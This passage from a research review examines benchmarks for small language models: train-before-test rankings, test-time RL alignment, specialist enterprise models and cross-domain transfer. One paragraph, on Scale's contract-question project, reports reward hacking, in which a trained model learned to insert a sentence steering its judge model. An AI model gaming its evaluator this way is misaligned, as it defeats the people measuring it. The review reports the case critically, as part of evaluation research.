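Unequal practice may also explain why benchmarks disagree about which model is best. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models.

They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

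tau = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

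After practice, a single statistical component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models pre-trained with more computation tended to score higher on it. This suggests that much of the apparent specialisation among these models came from differences in practice. But the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so one component would probably account for most of the variation anyway. Comparing models of similar size would be a stricter test.

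The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Only two of the remaining 24 required the model to write out an answer, and none was as hard as AIME. The study therefore provides little evidence about small models built for long mathematical reasoning.

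### Practice without a training set

Many reasoning tests have no training questions, so researchers have to choose substitutes, and their choice can greatly affect the results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 worked examples from each of four public collections. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

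They propose test-time RL alignment (TTRA), which needs almost no labelled data. For mathematics it works as follows:

1. The researchers choose one question with a known answer. For MATH-500 this was an easy question from the test itself, and for AIME it was a question from 2023.
2. The model writes 32 answers to that question, and GRPO rewards the correct ones. Repeating this 100 times teaches the model what a readable answer looks like.
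3. The model then practises on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 solutions to each one, and GRPO rewards every solution that reaches the most common final answer. This lasts 300 steps, with four questions in each.
4. The researchers test the model on the same questions and average its score over 32 attempts at each.

The labelled example can be essential. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a medical diagnosis test, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. It earned rewards because its answers agreed with one another, but its accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among the four possible diagnoses.

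Writing more answers doesn't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the simple case of two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ, then the chance that a vote over m answers differs from the model's usual answer is at most

exp(−2m × (ρ − 0.5)²)

With 32 answers and ρ = 0.7, the vote is wrong at most 8% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, it is wrong at least 92% of the time, and adding more answers makes an error more likely. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that majority-vote rewards can reinforce wrong answers.

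In Wang and Heckel's checks, TTRA raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91, and the choice of labelled example changed MATH-500 scores by less than 1 point. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, TTRA took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. TTRA does not suit code, because two correct programs can look completely different and there is no simple final answer to vote on.

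### A 27-point lead almost disappears

Wang and Heckel applied TTRA to the Qwen2.5-Math base models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and to versions other teams had trained further. In published results, the tuned 7-billion-parameter versions led their base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model went through TTRA, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. The average gap was also small across MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME, for both model sizes. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from fine-tuning and RLVR come from task familiarity rather than better reasoning.

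Some of the original lead came from how other researchers had prompted the base model. Wang and Heckel took its starting score from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the model with several prompts. Like Wu and colleagues, they found it did better on MATH-500 without a chat template. It scored 69.0% without one, 61.6% with four worked examples and 0% with DeepSeek's R1 template.

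The tuned models had also been trained on questions like those in the test. Liu and colleagues trained their version, Oat-Zero, on questions from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Their base model had not had this extra training, so a direct comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of better reasoning.

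### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

TTRA is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the same algorithm that many developers use, so it teaches a model more than the format. After 400 steps, the base model is another tuned model. Equal scores therefore show that a short, nearly label-free recipe works about as well as several published ones. This is important, but it doesn't show that the published recipes taught only familiarity with the task.

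Majority-vote training also makes a model more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 45% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, while a tuned version solves it in 90%. The correct answer is the most common one for both, so after TTRA both may solve the problem nearly every time. The 45-point gap disappears, although it mattered to anyone who asked the original models only once. Wang and Heckel attribute the lost lead to familiarity, but part of that lead probably came from the tuned model's greater reliability.

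Memorisation is another concern, because Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data probably included much of MATH-500. If the model's most common answer to a question is one it has memorised, rewarding the majority answer will make it recall that answer more often. The base model could then catch up with a tuned version by recalling answers that the tuned version worked out.

Wang and Heckel applied TTRA to 250 of the MATH-500 questions and tested the models on the other 250. Scores on the two halves were almost identical across a range of Qwen and Llama models, so TTRA was not simply teaching the models answers to the questions they practised on. But both halves were public before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math, so practice on one half could make that model better at recalling answers to the other, and the scores would still match.

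Their Llama results are a better reply, since earlier tests found little sign that Llama models had memorised MATH-500. They used both a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training and the version Liu and colleagues had trained from it.

| Model (score in %) | MATH-500, published → after TTRA | OlympiadBench, published → after TTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 → 40.5 | 0.1 → 9.6 |
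| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 → 46.3 | 14.7 → 12.5 |
| Lead of the tuned model | 49.4 → 5.8 | 14.6 → 2.9 |

The model already had mathematical ability when it scored 0.6%, since it reached 40.5% after so little practice. Most of the 49-point lead therefore did not reflect better reasoning, and memorised Qwen answers cannot explain the result. But the extra pre-training leaves some doubt, because Wang and Heckel do not report checking that material for overlap with the test.

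The tuned model still solved 14% more problems than the base model on MATH-500 and 31% more on OlympiadBench. Its scores also fell below the published ones, which accounts for nearly 4 points of the narrowing of the gap on MATH-500. TTRA may have made the model slightly worse, or the two teams may have tested it under different conditions.

AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5-Math, so it would give a cleaner answer for Qwen. Wang and Heckel included it, but it has too few problems to reveal a small difference. A larger set of new problems, with separate questions for practice and the final test, would be more informative.

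### The lead that distillation left

The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the Qwen2.5-Math model trained on R1's solutions, which kept a consistent lead after TTRA. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that distillation from a strong teacher can produce lasting improvements in reasoning. Yue and colleagues' pass@k results for a distilled model also suggest this.

The distilled model's lead might have been even larger with a higher token limit. Wang and Heckel limited each solution to 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of what Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed most models. R1-style models tend to write long solutions, so the limit probably hurt the distilled model more than the others.

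A lead that remains after equal practice could also mean that the practice was too short. Train-before-test assumes that every model gets enough practice that more would make little difference. A few hundred training steps may teach a model an answer format but not the habit of working through a long solution and checking it. Whether that habit counts as familiarity or skill is partly a matter of definition, but a model that keeps using it on new problems has gained something useful.

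VibeThinker-3B learned from strong teacher models' solutions before reinforcement learning, so it is more like DeepSeek-R1-Distill than like the models whose lead vanished. A direct test would be to train Qwen3.5-4B on Weibo's practice material and compare the two models on new contests. If VibeThinker's 28-point lead on IMO-AnswerBench disappeared, the material would explain the lead, and Weibo's training method would account for less of it.

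Two models may also benefit unequally from identical practice, because the form of practice can favour one over the other. *Learning on the Job* (2025) compared majority-vote practice on the test questions with practice on related questions chosen from a large collection. The related questions worked better on most tests for Qwen3-8B, while majority voting worked better for a stronger 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

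### Diagnoses from unfamiliar models

Lack of practice can also make a small model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel tested this with MIMIC-CDM, a set of real clinical cases that the model must diagnose. They gave each model the patient's history, examination findings, test results and imaging reports in a single prompt, along with diagnostic criteria. The labelled stage of TTRA used four cases, one for each possible diagnosis.

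Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 21.9% before TTRA, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after it. MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as the doctors in an earlier study. These models evidently had some relevant ability that did not show up in the direct test.

The comparison with doctors covers only a narrow part of diagnosis. The cases involved four illnesses, but a doctor seeing a patient with stomach pain must consider far more and decide which tests to order. The models received all the results at once, and another language model had shortened the long reports. The models had also practised on the cases used to score them. Wang and Heckel did not try the version of the test in which the model must ask for information step by step.

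### Specialist models for business tasks

Companies that sell AI services often compare a small model trained for one task with a large model that has had no such training. Scale AI, which helps companies build specialised systems, made this comparison in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025). It trained open Qwen3 models to turn an insurance company's questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its best model got 46.9% of the queries right, while the best untuned model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, got 21.9%.

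The insurance data was sensitive, so Scale tested only open models that it could run itself. The best untuned model it tested was therefore not necessarily the best available. The test may also have been small. Experts wrote 506 examples in all, and the four scores in Scale's text are all multiples of 1/32. If there were 32 test questions, the result was 15 correct against 7, which is probably a real difference, but one of very uncertain size.

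Snowflake's *1.7B > 235B* (2026) makes a bolder comparison, though it also promotes the computing platform on which the company trained the model. The task was to turn a doctor-patient conversation into a four-section clinical note. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 19,939 artificial conversations, and Snowflake trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this kind of material with GRPO. Each note could earn 1 point for correct format and 4 points from an 8-billion-parameter judge model, but a note in the wrong format earned nothing.

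On 4,028 held-out conversations, the small model matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter one in every section of the note. These scores also came from a language model. Snowflake acknowledges that a different judge could give different scores and does not claim that they measure true clinical quality. The small model was trained to score well with an automatic judge, while the large one was not. Doctors reading notes from real conversations might rank the two differently.

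An automatic judge can be badly misleading, as Scale found in a separate project. Chan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about contracts, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The model learned to add a sentence telling the judge that the question was unanswerable. After 300 steps, it scored 90% with the original judge prompt but only 32% with a new one that guarded against this trick. The same change lowered GPT-5's score only from 76% to 73%.

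With the problem fixed, Scale reports 83.6% for its best tuned model and 79.6% for the best untuned rival. Scale does not say whether the test questions came from different contracts than the training questions. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model on new contracts, because the whole dataset contains only 30.

Crawford (2026), in *Stop Making Models Bigger, Make Them Behave*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that Snorkel AI and a Berkeley team trained to answer questions from a database of company accounts. It scored 59.7% on Snorkel's own benchmark, while an untuned Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 51.4%. Crawford works for Snorkel, which sells training data.

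When asked about the growth of YouTube's advertising revenue, the large model queried a table that didn't exist, guessed again, and then made up an answer. It never used the tool that lists the available tables. The trained model listed the tables, checked the columns, corrected one failed query and found the answer. The large model could certainly calculate a growth rate, but it hadn't learned the routine for this database.

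The best version of the model had practised only on questions about a single table, but its training carried over to a harder set of 79 questions that required several tables. However, its lead of 7.7 points over the large model on that set is only about 1.2 standard errors, treating the scores as independent.

### What a tuned large model would score

None of these companies reports what happened when the large model got the same training.

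| Task (score in %) | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance queries (Scale) | not given for the best model | 46.9 | 21.9 | not reported |
| Financial questions (Snorkel) | about half the tuned score | 59.7 | 51.4 | not reported |
| Harder financial questions (Snorkel) | 13.9 | 26.6 | 18.9 | not reported |

On the harder financial questions, training added 12.7 points to the small model's score. If the large model gained as much, it would score 31.6% and lead again. Its actual score could be higher or lower, but it would probably still lead, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after equal practice, the scores of 56 models closely followed the amount of computation used in pre-training.

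After the same training, a larger model might do only slightly better than a small one on a simple task. Snowflake's model produced correctly formatted notes 99.98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A larger model would be more likely to do better on tasks that need broad knowledge or difficult reasoning. These results therefore support training for a specific task, but they aren't evidence that size no longer matters.

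### When a buyer needs the untuned comparison

For a buyer, the unequal comparison is often the right one. A hospital may have to choose between renting a large model as it is and training a small one to run on its own computers. The score of a tuned 235-billion-parameter model is irrelevant if the hospital cannot afford to train or run it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt point out that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, and recommend direct testing for finding out whether a model is ready to use.

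The buyer should then compare the small model with the best untuned model they could use. Snorkel AI describes closed frontier models as more accurate than most open ones on its financial benchmark. rLLM's *Projects*, a page from the Berkeley team, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.6%, slightly above the trained model's 59.7%. *FinQA* (Roongta, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1 at 62.7% and o3-mini at 63.8%. On the harder questions, those two scored 37.9% and 30.4%, against 26.6% for the trained model. A buyer who could send data to an outside company would have had more accurate options without training, though perhaps at a higher running cost.

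The untuned model should also be tested with a good prompt. An instruction to list the tables before writing a query might have prevented the large model's mistake about YouTube, and trying one would cost almost nothing. Crawford puts the cost of one training run at under $500, but that excludes the work of the experts who wrote and checked the questions. If a better prompt closes most of the gap, the buyer may not need a specialist model.

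## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

A small model can beat a large one at querying company accounts without being better at anything else. The most direct test of general improvement is to train a model in one domain and test it in others. If its scores in the other domains rise too, the model has learned something the domains share, although this may only be how to give a readable answer.

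Near transfer is a gain on another test in the same domain, such as a second mathematics test. Far transfer is a gain in a domain outside the training, such as code, science, law or conversation. If training improves only domain skill, it should produce near transfer but not far transfer. If it improves the model generally, it should produce both. Shallow generalization, in which gains are limited to one benchmark, would produce neither. Training can also cause losses elsewhere, which researchers call forgetting.

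### From one mathematics test to another

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, then tested them on six other mathematics tests. They used two group sizes for GRPO and measured both pass@1 and pass@5, which gave 72 results. In 58 of them, the trained model scored higher than the starting model.

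Much of this success came from tests closely related to GSM8K. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, and other teams had generated MetaMathQA and OpenMath2 from GSM8K and MATH training questions. On these three tests, 35 of 36 results improved. On MATH-500, AIME 2026 and NuminaMath, 23 of 36 improved, though in six of the other 13 the model scored zero on AIME both before and after. On two harder contest sets not included in the count of 72, 15 of 24 results improved.

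The gains also shrank as the questions became less familiar. With the smaller group size, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 25.6% to 40.3% on GSM-Plus but only from 15.0% to 15.5% on MATH-500. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, gained more on MATH-500, rising from 70.8% to 75.7% with the larger group size. Gains in mathematics therefore seem to carry over to similar problems, but how much depends on the model.

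The same recipe worked less well in other domains. After training on multiple-choice science questions, only 28 of 72 results on other multiple-choice tests improved, and after training on code, 17 of 36 results on other coding tests did. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice tests depend on knowledge that the training did not supply.

The number of attempts allowed per question also affects these scores. In two-thirds of the multiple-choice results, a question counted as correct if any of three or five attempts was right, and five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time. A model that becomes more consistent can score lower on such a measure without becoming less accurate on a single attempt. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 40.1% to 41.6% with the larger group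 size, while its pass@5 fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

The training method seems to matter a great deal for far transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used full solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded only the final answer.

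They then gave both versions twelve tests in three groups. All scores are percentages.

| Group | Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
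| | LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

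Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transfer ratio, which they call the Transferability Index and express as a percentage. For each test, they divide the gain by the starting score. Then

transfer ratio = average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

After reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. On the non-reasoning tests they were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.52. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.52 / 1.76, or about 0.29. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the ratio is −0.41, because the model got better at mathematics and worse on every non-reasoning test.

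The ratio can mislead because relative gains magnify changes in low scores. CoQA, which started at 10%, accounts for most of the 0.29, and without it the ratio would be about 0.05. A small gain in mathematics can also make the ratio very large. Another SFT version, trained on solutions written without the teacher's long "thinking" stage, improved little in mathematics and had a ratio of 7.4 on the other reasoning tests. Gains in points are easier to interpret. Reinforcement learning added an average of 26.2 points in mathematics and 7.6 on the non-reasoning tests.

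On the other reasoning tests, the scores in the table give almost equal ratios, 0.86 for SFT and 0.84 for reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues print 0.69 and 0.80, which do not follow from their own scores. The ratios are close mostly because of ACPBench. The starting model scored 10.7% on it, which is worse than guessing on any multiple-choice test with fewer than ten options, so learning to give a readable choice probably accounts for much of the rise. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning added 9.5 points on average and SFT added 0.9. The 11-point rise in code after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone is the best evidence of far transfer in the experiment.

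The team also surveyed released models. All nine SFT models had negative ratios on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had positive ones. But seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which can gain simply by learning to answer the question. The controlled experiment avoids this problem, but it used a learning rate (the size of each update) 50 times higher for SFT, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

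Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on smaller models with the same 47,000 problems. They averaged nothing across domains, but their five tests of science, medicine and common sense give these means:

| Model (average of five tests, %) | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion) | 38.0 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
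| Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion) | 53.7 | 40.8 | 55.6 |

More than four-fifths of the smaller model's gain came from two tests. On CommonsenseQA, its score rose from 20.1%, about what guessing among five options would give, to 50.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 77.6% on that test and did not improve. Reinforcement learning on mathematics thus seems to have helped most where the starting model's answers did not reflect its existing knowledge.

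### Lost ability or lost format

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report an extreme failure of transfer in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on either 3.2 million mathematics examples or 2.6 million coding examples. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 93.6% on MATH-500 but zero on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. The coding model of the same size scored 58.7% on LiveCodeBench and 0.1% on MATH-500. At every size, the mathematics models' pass@1 on code was at most 0.4%, and the coding models' pass@1 on mathematics was at most 0.1%. Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on only one domain is not enough for reasoning to generalise.

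The coding model's zeros may simply mean that it stopped putting answers in boxes, perhaps because it answered every question with a program. Before any fine-tuning, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2% on MATH-500 under strict marking, which required a boxed answer, and 61.8% under lenient marking, which accepted the answer anywhere in the output. It seems unlikely that training on code erased nearly all of that mathematical ability. However, Hassid and colleagues report lenient marking only for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the zeros whether the coding model lost its mathematical ability or stopped using the required format.

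The SFT model in Huan and colleagues' experiment probably had a similar problem. HaluEval questions have true-or-false answers, so the model's score of 2.3% is far below what guessing would produce. When they asked this kind of model for a resignation email, it filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem. Users get poor answers whether a model has lost the right format or the knowledge itself, but a developer could probably restore the format with much less effort.

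Another experiment by Hassid and colleagues bears more directly on whether a high mathematics score requires general ability. They fine-tuned models from random parameters, with no pre-training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on MATH-500, compared with 90.1% for the version with normal pre-training. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 25.3% of the problems from a student contest held in November 2025, about seven months after the training set's release.

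These models were trained only on mathematics problems and solutions written by stronger models, so they cannot have learned much about anything else, yet they could solve new contest problems. A small model can therefore score well in mathematics with very little general ability. Pre-training still made the models considerably better, and the experiment does not show that ordinary small models are equally narrow.

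### Why reinforcement learning may disturb a model less

Because reinforcement learning strengthens a model's own answers, it is less likely than SFT to change how the model writes in general. Huan and colleagues measured this change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ. On IFEval's instructions, the divergence from the starting model was 0.283 for the SFT version trained on shorter solutions and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning version.

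Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of two or more models with one shared list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity, ideally one with a recognisable role. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers feed the same text to the original model and the trained one, and record the activity in a middle layer of each.
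2. The crosscoder learns to rebuild both recordings from a small number of active features. For each feature it learns one set of weights for the original model and another for the trained one.
3. The researchers compare the total size of the two sets of weights.

If O is the total for the original model and T the total for the trained one,

share = T / (O + T)

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features with a share above 0.8 and lost some of the original model's features, while reinforcement learning produced few new features and lost few of the original ones. The features most specific to SFT appeared early in training and stayed, while those specific to reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

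The team then searched for features that might cause far transfer. They looked at questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and kept only the features that became clearly more active on such questions in all five tests. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them on made the original models answer 12% to 56% correctly. Shi and colleagues infer that the original models already had the knowledge, and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of general-purpose controls for using it. This fits the pass@k evidence that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable.

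The choice of questions makes these numbers less impressive. The original model had failed every question and the trained model had passed every one, so any interference could only raise the original model's score and lower the trained model's. If forcing a feature on made the original model switch to another option at random, it would get a third of four-option questions right. Only some of the reported gains are clearly above that. The gains on PIQA, one of two extra tests, were 28% and 33%, but its questions have only two options, so any change to the original model's answer would be a correction.

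Shi and colleagues report no control experiment that uses randomly chosen features and scores all the questions. Such a control would show how much of the effect is specific to these features. Their finding that SFT changes more of a model's internal activity is better supported, since they also found it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Code, law and medicine in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

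Reinforcement learning does not always produce far transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It used GRPO to train each copy on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code, or general reasoning. The table shows the change in pass@1, in points.

| Tests | After mathematics training | After code training | After general training |
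|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Code | +1.7 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| General (medicine, law, finance, checking facts in tables) | −1.9 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

The first figure is 3.1 rather than 1.2 in another chart in the paper. Mathematics training helped with code, but code training did not help with mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between domains with similar patterns of reasoning, and that the step-by-step logic of mathematics and code does not help with looser problems in law or medicine.

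The last row does not support that explanation well, because training on general problems lowered the general scores by more than training on mathematics did. Distance from the training domain therefore cannot be the whole cause. The general tests may have too little in common with one another, or with the general training problems, to count as one domain. Training may also have changed how the model presents its answers.

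The team's survey of 14 released models shows signs of this second problem. One of the models, Fino1-8B, specialises in finance. The model it was built from scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose only answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the marking program probably couldn't read most of the answers.

The survey's results also varied widely around its averages, which were a gain of 3.6 points in the domains each model had trained on and a loss of 1.5 elsewhere. Changes outside the training domains ranged from −28 to +46 points. Models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, which seems to contradict the controlled experiment. But the survey included only three such models, and one gained 39.3 points while the other two averaged 3.5.

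DeepScaleR, the small mathematics model whose gain held up best in repeated measurement, is a more useful case. It improved by 5.4 points in mathematics, 2.3 in code and 1.7 on the general tests. If those figures are right, some of its improvement carried over, but the gains in code and on the general tests were each less than half the gain in mathematics.

### Training on games

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared copies of Qwen3.5-4B trained with reinforcement learning on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games included puzzles, mazes and arcade games, all shown as grids of text symbols.

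All the models then took 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles about algebra, geometry, graphs, visual patterns and similar subjects. With up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, the scores were:

| Training | Reasoning Gym (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 56.0 |
| Code | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

Familiarity with the questions does not easily explain the games result, because the model had practised choosing moves and the test required direct answers. The score also rose on puzzles that Reasoning Gym does not class as games, from 48.5% to 58.1% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

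The 1.2-point lead of games over mathematics is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points, but this covers only uncertainty in testing, not variation between training runs, because the team trained each model once. Mathematics training scored higher than game training at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The mathematics and coding models also practiced on only a hundred fixed problems, while the game tasks could supply new situations indefinitely.

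It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in reasoning. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 22.6% before game training to 6.5% after it. This 16-point drop is more than twice the 7.4-point gain in accuracy, so the whole gain could come from the model finishing more of its answers. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this effect alone cannot explain the differences between the three kinds of training, though it could still explain much of the improvement they share.

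On real mathematics contests, where the model could write up to about 65,000 tokens, game training barely changed the score (78.6% before and 78.4% after). On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. Game training therefore improved scores on artificial puzzles, but these tests detected no improvement in contest mathematics or practical programming. Running Reasoning Gym again with a much higher token limit would help show whether the model had become better at the puzzles or only quicker.

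### Failed reasoning and missing facts

Training a model on mathematics doesn't teach it pharmacology. If the model does no better on a medical exam afterward, its reasoning gains may not have carried over, or they may have carried over but the model lacks the medical knowledge to answer correctly. VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores in mathematics and science could likewise reflect either limited transfer of reasoning or missing scientific knowledge.

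Some results are consistent with the idea that missing knowledge limits how far gains carry over. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Huan and colleagues' model gained 10.9 points in code, which needs few outside facts, but only 2.6 on HeadQA's medical exams. Shi and colleagues' models gained 1.0 and 2.4 points on the same exams. The 15.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is only a partial exception, because long calculation helps with its questions as well as recall.

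Missing facts probably don't explain the losses in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Their test of facts in tables includes the table, and PubMedQA questions normally come with the research summary needed to answer them. A model that had become better at reasoning in general should have improved on such questions, unless its answers weren't readable.

Shi and colleagues' argument that the knowledge was already present applies only to questions the trained model eventually got right. Their experiment left out the questions that both versions failed, where missing facts would matter most.

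A better experiment would ask each question twice, once alone and once with the relevant facts. Suppose training on mathematics leaves a model's score at 40% on legal questions asked alone, but raises its score from 55% to 65% when the prompt includes the relevant laws. That would mean the reasoning had transferred but the model lacked the legal knowledge. If neither score changed, the reasoning had probably not transferred. None of these six studies made this comparison.

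### Where the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because some studies tested domains closer to the training domain than others did. The table shows the effects, in points, of training on mathematics alone. The mathematics column gives an average over several tests for Huan et al. and Hu et al., and results on MATH-500 for Shi et al. and Hassid et al. The starting scores for Hassid et al. use lenient marking. The last column covers different tests in each study, so only the direction of change is really comparable.

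| Study and model size | Method | Mathematics | Code | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, 14 billion | Reinforcement learning | +26.2 | +10.9 | +7.6 |
| Huan and colleagues, 14 billion | SFT | +22.1 | −7.8 | −24.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | +31.4 | not reported | +1.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, 7 billion | SFT | +29.2 | not reported | −12.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +1.7 | −1.9 |
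| Hassid and colleagues, 7 billion | SFT | +31.8 | −10.6 | not reported |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 4 billion | Reinforcement learning | not reported | not reported | +6.3 |

Both teams that tested reinforcement learning on mathematics found that it improved performance on code, while no team found this for SFT on mathematics alone. The zeros that Hassid and colleagues reported do not contradict the gains on Reasoning Gym, because the training methods were different. They also do not contradict Ghosh and colleagues' 58 improvements out of 72, because those are all near transfer.

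Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on tasks such as conversation, law and medicine, while Hu and colleagues found that it reduced performance. The starting models may explain the difference. Huan and colleagues began with a base model that scored only 10% on questions about a passage it was given, so it could gain a lot by learning to answer properly. Hu and colleagues began with a distilled model, which had already learned to reason at length from R1. It improved very little even in mathematics, so it had little gain to transfer. It was also nine times smaller. Training base and distilled models of several sizes on the same problems would show which of these differences matters.

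So far, the evidence that gains carry over to very different domains is weakest for smaller models, where the question matters most. The largest gains outside mathematics and code came either from a 14-billion-parameter model or on tests where the model scored no better than chance before training.

Developers also rarely train on one domain alone. Weibo, for example, trained VibeThinker-3B on several. Hassid and colleagues leave the effect of such mixtures to future work, but mixed training may well prevent the losses that SFT caused here. It also makes transfer much harder to detect in a finished model, because a good score in a second domain may come from training on that domain.

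## Small models against frontier models of earlier years

A small model's scores don't show which part of its training produced them, but they can be compared with those of frontier models from one or two years ago, which were good at many things. If the small model matches one of them on every kind of task, its gain is probably general. If it matches one only in contest mathematics and code, the gain looks more like domain skill, or familiarity with those tests.

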